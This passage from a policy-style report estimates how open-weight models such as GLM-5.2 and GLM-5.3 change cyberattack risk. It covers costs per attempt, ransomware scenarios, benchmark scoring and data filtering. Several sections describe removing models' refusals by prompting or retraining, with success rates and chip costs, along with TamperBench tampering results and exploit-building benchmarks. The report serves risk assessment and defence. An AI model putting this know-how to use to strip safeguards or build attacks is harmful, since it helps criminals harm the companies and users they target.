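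Labour limits the number of attempts far more than computing does. The researchers estimate that an average attempt takes one person four to five days, which costs roughly $500 at their assumed salary of $30,000 a year for a Russian specialist. It would then matter little whether the AI cost $2 or $40 to run, unless it also replaced much of that person's work. Some of the experts thought it could, because the technical parts take the most time. Others doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, because doing so would attract police attention.

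The experts also disagreed about whether AI would create new gangs. Some said the hardest part of entering the business is being accepted by the established groups that supply the ransomware, not mastering the technology. One such group, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. If these experts are right, a model that is easy to adapt would not add many gangs in this scenario, though it might in a simpler kind of crime.

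The published estimates of dollar losses with AI come from the simulated experts. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely loss was about $103 million a year, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, the most likely loss was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $102 million and $103 million figures are calculated differently, so the $1 million difference between them doesn't measure how much risk AI added. The first is the product of four best estimates, while the second is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, in which a few enormous losses raise the average far above the most likely value. Murray and colleagues compare averages instead, and by that measure AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

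### How uncertain the mapping is

The top of the range for the best AI of October 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. Much of this uncertainty comes from the step between benchmark results and real attacks, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attempts, were up to 70% lower.

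Some of the human estimates were also odd. One expert gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. Another estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

Turning a benchmark result into a level of ability also loses information. SaferAI ranked BountyBench's 47 tasks from easiest to hardest with the help of AI. OpenAI's o3 solved five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the ranks added up to no more than 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated o3 as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. But o3 had failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three harder ones. It also had three attempts at each task, so the result is a poor guide to what it could do reliably.

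In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which lowers the average even if the attackers do equally well. So part of the apparent reduction probably comes from the method.

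Other simplifications probably make the estimates too low. Experts find it hard to judge rare but catastrophic losses, and *Methodology* recommends modelling these separately. The calculation also leaves out the additional attackers that a higher chance of success would probably attract. But it also leaves out any improvement in defences, which would reduce the harm.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers mainly so that other experts can see where they disagree. Some predictions are also specific enough to test. For example, one model predicts that ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI can do every task in BountyBench. According to *Methodology*, the rise should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

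## How easily a model can be adapted for misuse

An open-weight model may fail to help someone with harmful plans because it refuses or because it is not good enough at the task. Removing refusals usually takes little further training, because the knowledge is already in the model and only the way it responds has to change. Adding ability takes more training, because the model has to learn something new.

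Both costs are part of F, the amount a person spends on adaptation before the first attempt. For refusals, F is sometimes zero.

### What models refuse by default

In 2026 SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, often refused. Someone misusing GLM-5.2 for tasks like these would not need to train it to stop refusing.

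Government testers got similar results. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. They presumably blocked some, so SaferAI's result doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 never refuses. According to Forkast, British and American testers found that Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open model, helped with exploits and other offensive work "without pushback".

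GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. However, simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, according to Anthropic's report on the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a commentary on the report, attributes the 64% to a technique that needs only a prompt and the 100% to one that changes the model's weights. Anthropic made 50 attempts with each technique, so the prompt technique's true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

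None of these techniques succeeded against Claude, but this is partly because of a difference in access. Vonk notes that Anthropic could try only the prompt on Claude, because the other two techniques need a kind of control that the company doesn't give its customers. Z.ai could have blocked those two as well if it had kept GLM-5.3 closed.

The effect of default refusals on marginal risk depends on the baseline. If a new open model refuses every harmful request but is no better at hacking than GLM-5.2, its refusals make almost no difference, because anyone it refuses can go back to GLM-5.2. If the new model is much better at hacking, its refusals matter more, and so does the price of removing them.

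### The price of removing refusals

Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals. According to Vonk, this took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards, the model refused only 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic estimates that a team with previous experience would need about 600 hours of chip time, or $1,200.

These prices appear to cover only chip rental, at $2 an hour. Forty hours of work by someone who earns $100 an hour would add $4,000. The total would still be tiny compared with the cost of developing such a model.

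In the formula for expected successes, a person with $10,000 who spends $4,400 on adaptation loses 44% of the attempts they could otherwise afford. An experienced team with the same budget that spends only $1,200 loses 12%, and someone who spends $4,400 out of $1 million loses less than half a percent. Adaptation also doesn't have to remove every refusal. If the modified model still refuses 12% of the time, the user wastes about one attempt in eight, and refusals take no effort to recognise.

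Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. The $4,400 figure is still fairly trustworthy, because it is what Anthropic says it spent, and anyone with the weights and a similar budget could check it. The $1,200 figure is less trustworthy because it is an estimate from a footnote.

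Anthropic's commercial interest matters more for how it describes the release. Its report says that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, as it had announced in advance, to test and strengthen its safety controls. Anthropic's report doesn't mention this delay. Some advocates of open models have commercial interests too. Newsroom America (2026) identifies Anthropic's main opponent in the dispute as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on.

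Although GLM-5.3 is cheap to adapt, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it by 6 October 2026, more than a month after the weights came out. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports this observation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence is limited because a month is short, victims seldom learn which model an attacker used, and Z.ai cannot see what people do with their own copies. Still, it is a reminder that cheap adaptation causes harm only if somebody also has a reason to attack, a good enough model and a way to profit.

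### Whether the model loses ability

Removing refusals can damage a model, and a badly damaged model adds little risk even if it never refuses. Anthropic found no drop in GLM-5.3's score on science questions after removing its refusals, and OpenAI had earlier found almost no loss of general ability in gpt-oss. Science questions are an indirect check for GLM-5.3, whose main danger is hacking, but if removing refusals didn't lower that score, it probably did little damage to the model's other abilities.

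Careless modification can damage a model's abilities far more. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified several small models to comply with harmful requests as much as possible, without regard to anything else. One of them, Qwen3-8B, went from answering 59% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge and reasoning to answering 18%. Judged by compliance alone, the modified model looked very dangerous. An assessor who reports only how often a modified model complies can therefore overstate the risk, and should retest the model's abilities after the modification.

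### Sharing modified copies

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

If one person spends $4,400 to make a copy and gives it to 999 others, the cost is $4.40 per user. A defence that made removal ten times as expensive would raise this to $44. It would stop many individuals from doing the work themselves, but it would protect the public only if nobody was willing to spend $44,000 and give away the result. The price of removal therefore matters mainly before the first good copy appears.

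According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Many of their users probably could not have modified the models themselves.

Downloading has some drawbacks. The person who made the copy may have damaged the model or hidden a backdoor in it, which is harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A criminal who downloads a model from a stranger has no recourse if it is faulty, and may want to test it first. Platforms that distribute models can also take copies down. Hugging Face, the largest of these platforms, has rules about what people may upload, but Casper and colleagues say that such platforms struggle to identify offending models reliably. A deleted copy can also reappear elsewhere.

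Some models lose part of their safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining models even on harmless material made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. A company that adapts an open model to answer insurance questions and then publishes it may have weakened the model's refusals without noticing.

### Do some models resist better than others?

If refusals were much harder to remove from one model than from another, that could change which model adds more risk. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such comparisons, because earlier researchers had used different methods, models and measures of success.

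Researchers tested 21 open models with up to about 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had altered to resist tampering. The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Most involved retraining on harmful material, two used harmless material to imitate accidental damage, and one interfered with the model's internal calculations while it ran.

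For each combination of model and method, the team ran 40 trials with different settings. From the versions whose score on the general knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth, it then picked the one that gave the most harmful answers. This limit excludes models that comply with every request but have become useless.

An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

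| Model | Highest score after tampering | Average over the malicious methods |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before the developer's later training | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, after it | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| The same Llama model with a defence called CRL | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The differences between the undefended models of similar size are usually too small to change a ranking. If the scores were proportional to a user's chance of success, the gap between 0.86 and 0.90 would change the expected number of successes by about 5%. In the invented example, the difference in cost per attempt changed that number by a factor of four.

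The models differed much more before anyone tampered with them. Two versions of Mistral-7B started at 0.31 and 0.64, but after tampering, every undefended model of that size scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A model's default behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave once modified.

TamperBench gives every model the same number of trials and records the score of the most harmful version, but it doesn't calculate what an attacker would have to pay to reach a given score, which could differ between models. The average score across the malicious methods gives a hint of that cost, since an attacker may have to search longer if most methods work badly. On this measure, Qwen3-4B was noticeably more resistant than its base version. Among the Llama models, the base versions were more resistant, so developers can't rely on their usual post-training to make a model harder to misuse.

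The models were also small. The team made a few checks on larger ones and found no sign that size helps. With one method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3, which is about ten times larger again, is consistent with this.

TamperBench's grader rewards answers that sound convincing, which can still be wrong. The benchmark measures whether somebody can remove a model's refusals, not whether the model then gives useful help.

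### Defences against tampering

Developers can try to train a model so that its refusals survive later modification. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models and found that none withstood the full range of tampering without a serious loss of ability.

The published Llama model with a defence called TAR had the best worst-case score, 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it answered only 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from misformatted answers and the rest from incorrect ones. Few developers would want to release a model that had lost so much ability, and few users, honest or not, would choose it.

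The defences worked better against a deliberately weakened form of tampering. After the team tuned a defence called Booster, it cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Defences like these might prevent some accidental damage or discourage people who give up easily.

Defences against retraining tend to prove weaker in outside tests than published claims suggest. Researchers often report that their defence survives thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one small update to the model's weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that has held up under outside testing is several hundred steps. They also point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That cost is far below the $4,400 for GLM-5.3, probably because much of the research uses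 small models. In their view, no safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, so the realistic aim is to make retraining inconvenient.

### Adding ability

Refusals do not matter if the model cannot do the task. To add the missing ability, a person needs suitable data, expertise, computing power and software tools, and a shortage of any one can stop the project.

The training data may be text, if the model lacks knowledge, or practice tasks, if it lacks a skill. Practice works best when a computer can check the result. Hacking is well suited to this kind of training because a program can immediately check whether an attack on a test machine succeeded. Practical biology is much less suited because a laboratory experiment may take days and need a trained person to judge the outcome.

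Adapting a model takes expertise to choose the data, notice when training has gone wrong, and tell whether the model has really improved or merely learned the test. It also takes tools, such as software that can run many practice attempts at once and keep them away from real systems. A person can hire experts or buy tools, but doing either for criminal work risks exposure.

The computing cost of adapting a model with reinforcement learning depends partly on how much the model costs to run, because it has to make many practice attempts. If training takes 100,000 attempts, they cost $200,000 at $2 each and $4 million at $40 each. A model that is cheaper to run is therefore also cheaper to improve, and comparing models as if adaptation and running costs were unrelated would miss this connection.

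OpenAI had all four resources when it trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, but the gain was still smaller than the margin of error. Z.ai achieved a much larger gain with GLM-5.3. According to the Chinese news report *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2, which has about 753 billion parameters, and obtained all the improvement from further training. It trained the model for longer, on a wider variety of tasks and with more reinforcement learning. Axios reports that some of this training involved finding software flaws in controlled environments.

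Within two months of releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, that scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. These are Z.ai's own figures, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

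General ability probably explains part of the contrast with gpt-oss. Training gpt-oss on more hacking puzzles did not fix the general weaknesses that limited it, such as mishandling its tools. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a much wider range of work, and the model improved at many things at once. Its score rose from 46.2% to 66.9% on a test of long software projects and from 4.6% to 28.3% on a test of command-line tasks. If hacking ability depends on these general skills, an attacker who wants to add it has to improve the whole model, which takes far more than a collection of hacking exercises.

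An ordinary criminal group could not do what Z.ai did, but the case matters for pre-release assessments because Z.ai got more than twice the score from the same base model. Testing GLM-5.2 as released, or after modest retraining, would not have shown that this was possible. Z.ai believes the base model is still far from its limit.

Once one group has trained a new ability into a model or removed its refusals, it can publish the weights for others to use. Z.ai paid for the training and published the weights, so nobody else has to repeat it. Most attackers would probably gain more by waiting for the next open model, which they can get for free, than from any training they could afford.

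### Size, architecture and release format

GLM-5.2's licence allows anyone to download, retrain and run it. Tom's Hardware points out that the model's size, around 744 billion parameters, is a bigger obstacle. A compressed version of GLM-5.3 needs about 464 gigabytes of chip memory just to run, according to Nvidia figures in overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026). It would barely fit on six data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

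Retraining usually takes much more memory than running, because the computer has to store the planned changes to the weights as well as the weights. A common rule of thumb for retraining every parameter is 16 bytes per parameter. For GLM-5.3, that is about 12,000 gigabytes, or 150 such chips, which would cost $300 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. They need far less memory and are often good enough to remove refusals, though they may be less suitable for teaching a model a difficult new skill.

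GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model like gpt-oss, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token (40 billion of 753 billion). This reduces the computation needed to retrain and run it, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory. Retraining can also be more awkward, because the software has to keep the different parts of the model in balance. A person with one powerful chip may therefore find an older, simpler model easier to modify than a newer one that does less computation per token.

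Compressed release formats lower the cost of each misuse attempt but make retraining slightly harder. Most of gpt-oss, for example, is stored at four bits per parameter, which allows only 16 different values for each stored number. Training makes changes so small that rounding would erase them, so retraining every parameter generally requires converting the weights to a finer format, which takes about four times the memory. Once somebody has published a converted copy, others can skip that step. Compressing the model again after training may undo some of the training. Compression can also weaken safeguards by itself, and Casper and colleagues list it among the changes that researchers have found to impair a model's safety.

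Hosted fine-tuning services remove much of the difficulty of adapting a model. The customer supplies the data, and the provider supplies the chips, the software and some of the know-how. This can cut a project from months to days for a business with no machine-learning staff. A malicious customer would save just as much time, but the provider can see the data and payment details and can refuse the job.

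Some developers also let customers fine-tune their closed models. They screen the data customers upload, but several research teams have got harmful training past such screening, and Casper and colleagues consider reliable detection an unsolved problem. A fair comparison between an open release and a closed one therefore has to include fine-tuning if the closed model's developer offers it. Closed models still have one advantage, because the developer can delete a modified version when it discovers abuse.

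### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous texts from the training data before the main training begins. The model may then never acquire the dangerous knowledge, in which case someone who strips out its refusals gains much less. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model, which is why a little retraining can bring it out again.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) had encouraging results with this approach. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about topics relevant to biological weapons, and the effect survived thousands of steps of later training. No defence that works by training the model to resist has remained as effective under outside testing. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien also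 co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues, so independent replications would be valuable, though the review cites other teams that found filtering effective against biological knowledge.

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but found that this had little effect. The two results could both be right, because filters differ in how much they catch and a larger model may learn more from whatever slips through. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to find it, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on the details of how a developer does it.

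Casper and colleagues review evidence suggesting that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well when it removes only narrow scientific topics. This may be because a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from related material. Filtering also does little to change general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests.

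Web access is another weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model without the dangerous knowledge could still answer questions about it when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI retrained for biology had a web browser, so it could look up some of what the filter had removed. A model that has to look up the subject may still help the user less than one that knows it. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test with large ones.

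In the risk formula, filtering training data makes it harder to add ability but no harder to remove refusals. Most of the added difficulty is in getting the data. An attacker who already has the right texts may need only minutes of computing to retrain a small model on them, while one who doesn't must find them and judge which are reliable. Filtering should therefore hinder novices more than experts, which is useful in biology, where OpenAI's threshold for High capability concerns help for novices. It reduces marginal risk less if an equally good unfiltered model can already be downloaded.

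Filtering is least promising against hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. According to 吕, Z.ai and more than ten security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects in the months after GLM-5.2's release and have been reporting them so the owners can fix them. A developer that wants its model to do this work has a reason to add training on software flaws, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

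## What each attempt costs to run

Companies that host AI models charge by the token, usually with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per success. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens, uses 4 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. Each success then costs $20 on average. If model B costs $5 per million tokens, uses 1 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $10.

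Cost per completed task is a better measure because it includes both token use and failures. In the risk formula, a success costs (c + v)/p, where v is the cost of checking. Cost per completed task leaves out v, so it equals c/p.

Closely related models can cost different amounts per task. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 have the same base model, but in general tests by Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $0.44. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports these figures, along with $0.84 for Kimi K3 and $2.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 may use more tokens than GLM-5.2, cost more per token, or both.

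Making a model cheaper to run doesn't make it more useful for a task if the user can't get past its refusals. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark with Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, according to The Next Web.

### AISI's prices for hacking tasks

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models. It reports prices alongside hacking scores.

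AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a weak code. Eighteen were suitable for technical people without security training, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model made five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

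AISI also used cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking even when new.

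AISI concluded from both kinds of test that the open models were four to seven months behind. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

AISI then worked out the costs at the developers' advertised prices:

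| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 | $85 | $1.19 |
| Narrow task that both models in the pair always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The first row is consistent with Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its American rivals. Opus 4.5 cost 71 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro for a range run but 45 times as much for a solved task. Opus 4.6 cost 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 for a range run but 2.5 times as much for a solved task. Comparing only the price of 100 million tokens would therefore overestimate DeepSeek's cost advantage and underestimate GLM-5.2's.

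Even for one model, the average price of a token varies with the task. The Opus range runs cost about $0.85 per million tokens. At that rate, five attempts using the full 2.5 million tokens each would cost less than $11, but AISI gives $12.50 and $15.17 for one narrow task. The task prices may come from runs with a higher token limit, or the average token may have cost more. Long runs can have a lower average price because the model keeps rereading its earlier work, and hosting companies usually give a large discount for text the model has just read.

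The second row covers only tasks that both models solved every time. On harder tasks, DeepSeek's failures would reduce its price advantage, but at these prices it remains cheaper per success unless its success rate is less than a 45th of Opus 4.5's. Checking costs reduce the advantage much faster. If each result took $10 worth of time to check, an attempt would cost $22.50 with Opus 4.5 and $10.28 with DeepSeek, so the cost ratio would fall from 45 to about 2.

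A low price is least useful on the range. For $85, a person could buy one run with Opus 4.5 or 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but if DeepSeek gets stuck at the same obstacle every time, the other 70 runs add nothing. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. If planning is the problem, repeated runs might help, since one might happen to stay on track.

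These are list prices, and the computing itself may cost more or less. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so it may have paid different prices from those in the table. A developer might also sell a model below cost to attract customers, in which case someone who rented chips to run DeepSeek V4 Pro privately would pay more than $1.19. List prices are a better guide to what people pay when they use the developer's own service.

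### How scores change with spending

A score measures how well a model does with one budget. AISI plotted each model's progress on the range against the tokens it had used. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. If AISI had stopped the runs at that point, the two models would have looked equally good.

A larger budget doesn't always change the ranking, but it can raise a model's score. AISI repeated the narrow tasks using its full set of 96 and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 with more time, a 24% increase, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

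Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, but attackers budget in dollars. On AISI's range, the same 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who spent $85 on DeepSeek would get about 7 billion tokens, 70 times as many as AISI allowed. The model stalled early, so most of those tokens might be wasted, but a test with equal token limits can't show whether they would be. A developer who wants to estimate marginal risk would learn more from a graph of successes against dollars.

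### Counting GLM-5.3's successes

Anthropic, CAISI and Z.ai have all used ExploitBench, but they count successes differently. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can, and the benchmark records which of 16 milestones it reaches, from causing a crash to taking full control.

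By Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), Blanco reports. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

CAISI gives partial credit by reporting the share of all milestones a model reached. Its report on GLM-5.2 lists scores of 21.4% for that model, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 later scored 32%, according to NIST.

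Z.ai also gives partial credit, but it pools three runs. If a model reaches one milestone in the first run and a different one in the second, it gets credit for both, according to Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2, 24.4%, is three percentage points higher than CAISI's. The pooling may account for that, though the two organisations also used different software around the model. Z.ai's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is close to CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview, but it took three runs.

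Scores that give partial credit can hide large differences in how often models complete an attack. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview reached an average of 9.90 of the 16 milestones, 1.8 times GPT-5.5's average of 5.51. But Mythos took full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 with two. The second comparison matters to an attacker who needs a working attack, while a skilled attacker who can finish a half-built one might also benefit from the partial successes.

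The success rate in The Decoder's article, 21 of 41 flaws, also looks far higher than Anthropic's 56 of 410 attempts, although both describe Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. The testers may have used different tools and definitions of success. They also counted in different units. If a model exploits a flaw once in ten attempts, that can count as a full success when counting flaws, but as only one success in ten when counting attempts. Calculating the cost of a success from the price per attempt requires the success rate per attempt.

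Anthropic ran a second test with 100 tasks from a private benchmark. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. For someone who wants a complete attack, the improvement from zero to 4% matters much more than the remaining gap. A success takes 25 attempts on average at 4% and about 17 at 6%. Despite its lower success rate, GLM-5.3 would therefore be the cheaper way to get a working attack on these tasks if each attempt cost less than two thirds as much as one with Mythos Preview. That is probably the case, since The Decoder describes Mythos as costing "a fortune" to run.

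Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models also depend on the tests. CAISI puts the gap at about four months, according to Blanco. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so CAISI's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the two are close. Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months, which would mean GLM-5.3 matches only closed models from before Mythos Preview.

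Epoch's estimate comes from an index that combines several hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3 may be better at building attacks from known flaws, which Anthropic tested, than at hacking in general. Older benchmarks can also distort comparisons between strong models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. Those scores hid how much better Mythos was at building attacks until harder tests such as ExploitBench came out.

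### Many attempts at the same task

If a model is cheap to run, someone can try the same task many times. Testers measure how much repeated attempts help by using pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's chance of solving task *i* in one attempt is pᵢ, its expected pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all the tasks.

A pass@k score is little help in estimating cost unless the tester also reports k, the number of attempts allowed per task. In October 2026 the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Those three successes would be far more worrying if they took 13 attempts, one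 per scenario, than if they took 1,300.

OpenAI used pass@k to examine whether repeated attempts alone could make gpt-oss dangerous. The team fitted a curve to its results and extended it to more attempts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* projects that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a pass@k of 75% on the professional-level puzzles.

The estimate is rough because it depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and a caption in the study gives the target as 50%, also with hundreds of attempts. Extra attempts usually help less and less because the first few solve the easier puzzles, leaving those the model rarely or never solves. If a quarter of the puzzles were beyond gpt-oss, no number of attempts would take it above 75%.

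The price of each attempt determines whether an attacker can afford 367 of them. They would cost about $184 per puzzle at $0.50 each and about $5,500 at $15 each. An attacker who stops after the first success would often pay less.

Pass@k also assumes that the attacker can recognise the successful attempt. This is easy in a capture-the-flag puzzle, where the hidden text is either right or wrong. When OpenAI had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and pick the best one itself, the model's score improved only slightly. Generating more ideas is of limited use without an external check on which of them work.

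OpenAI thought that hundreds of attempts might be feasible for well-funded attackers who work offline, for example by searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. If each attempt had a 2% chance of being noticed, an attacker making 367 attempts would go unnoticed in only about one campaign in 1,700. Cheap attempts therefore add more risk when attackers can practise on their own copy of the software and use only the finished attack on a real target.

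### The price of a working attack

Attackers can do that with published security fixes. When a software company fixes a flaw, many users remain vulnerable until they install the update, a period known as the patch gap. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that attackers can use the fix to find the flaw, and that a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public.

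In Epoch AI's Firefox study, the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

Anthropic reported a much lower figure for Chrome. GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). Blanco adds that the flaw was already public.

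The two prices differ by a factor of about 50, but they describe different models, browsers and flaws. Anthropic's figure also covers only one successful attempt, and an attacker would have to pay for the failed ones. If every attempt cost $20.40 and GLM-5.3 Flash succeeded about once in eight attempts, as the full GLM-5.3 did on ExploitBench, a success would cost about $167 on average. Epoch's figure is probably the better guide to what an attacker can expect to pay, because it covers six releases.

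A working attack can also be reused. If an attacker spends $1,000 on one and tries it on 10,000 people, it costs ten cents per person. The $1,000 is then closer to the one-off adaptation cost F in the risk formula than to the running cost c. But a browser attack loses most of its value as users install the update that fixes the flaw, so an attacker has to find victims quickly.

For an established gang, the difference between $20 and $1,000 may hardly matter. SaferAI's ransomware scenario assumes an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack, and $1,000 is less than 1% of that. The lower price matters more to amateurs and to people who want to attack many pieces of software that each have few users.

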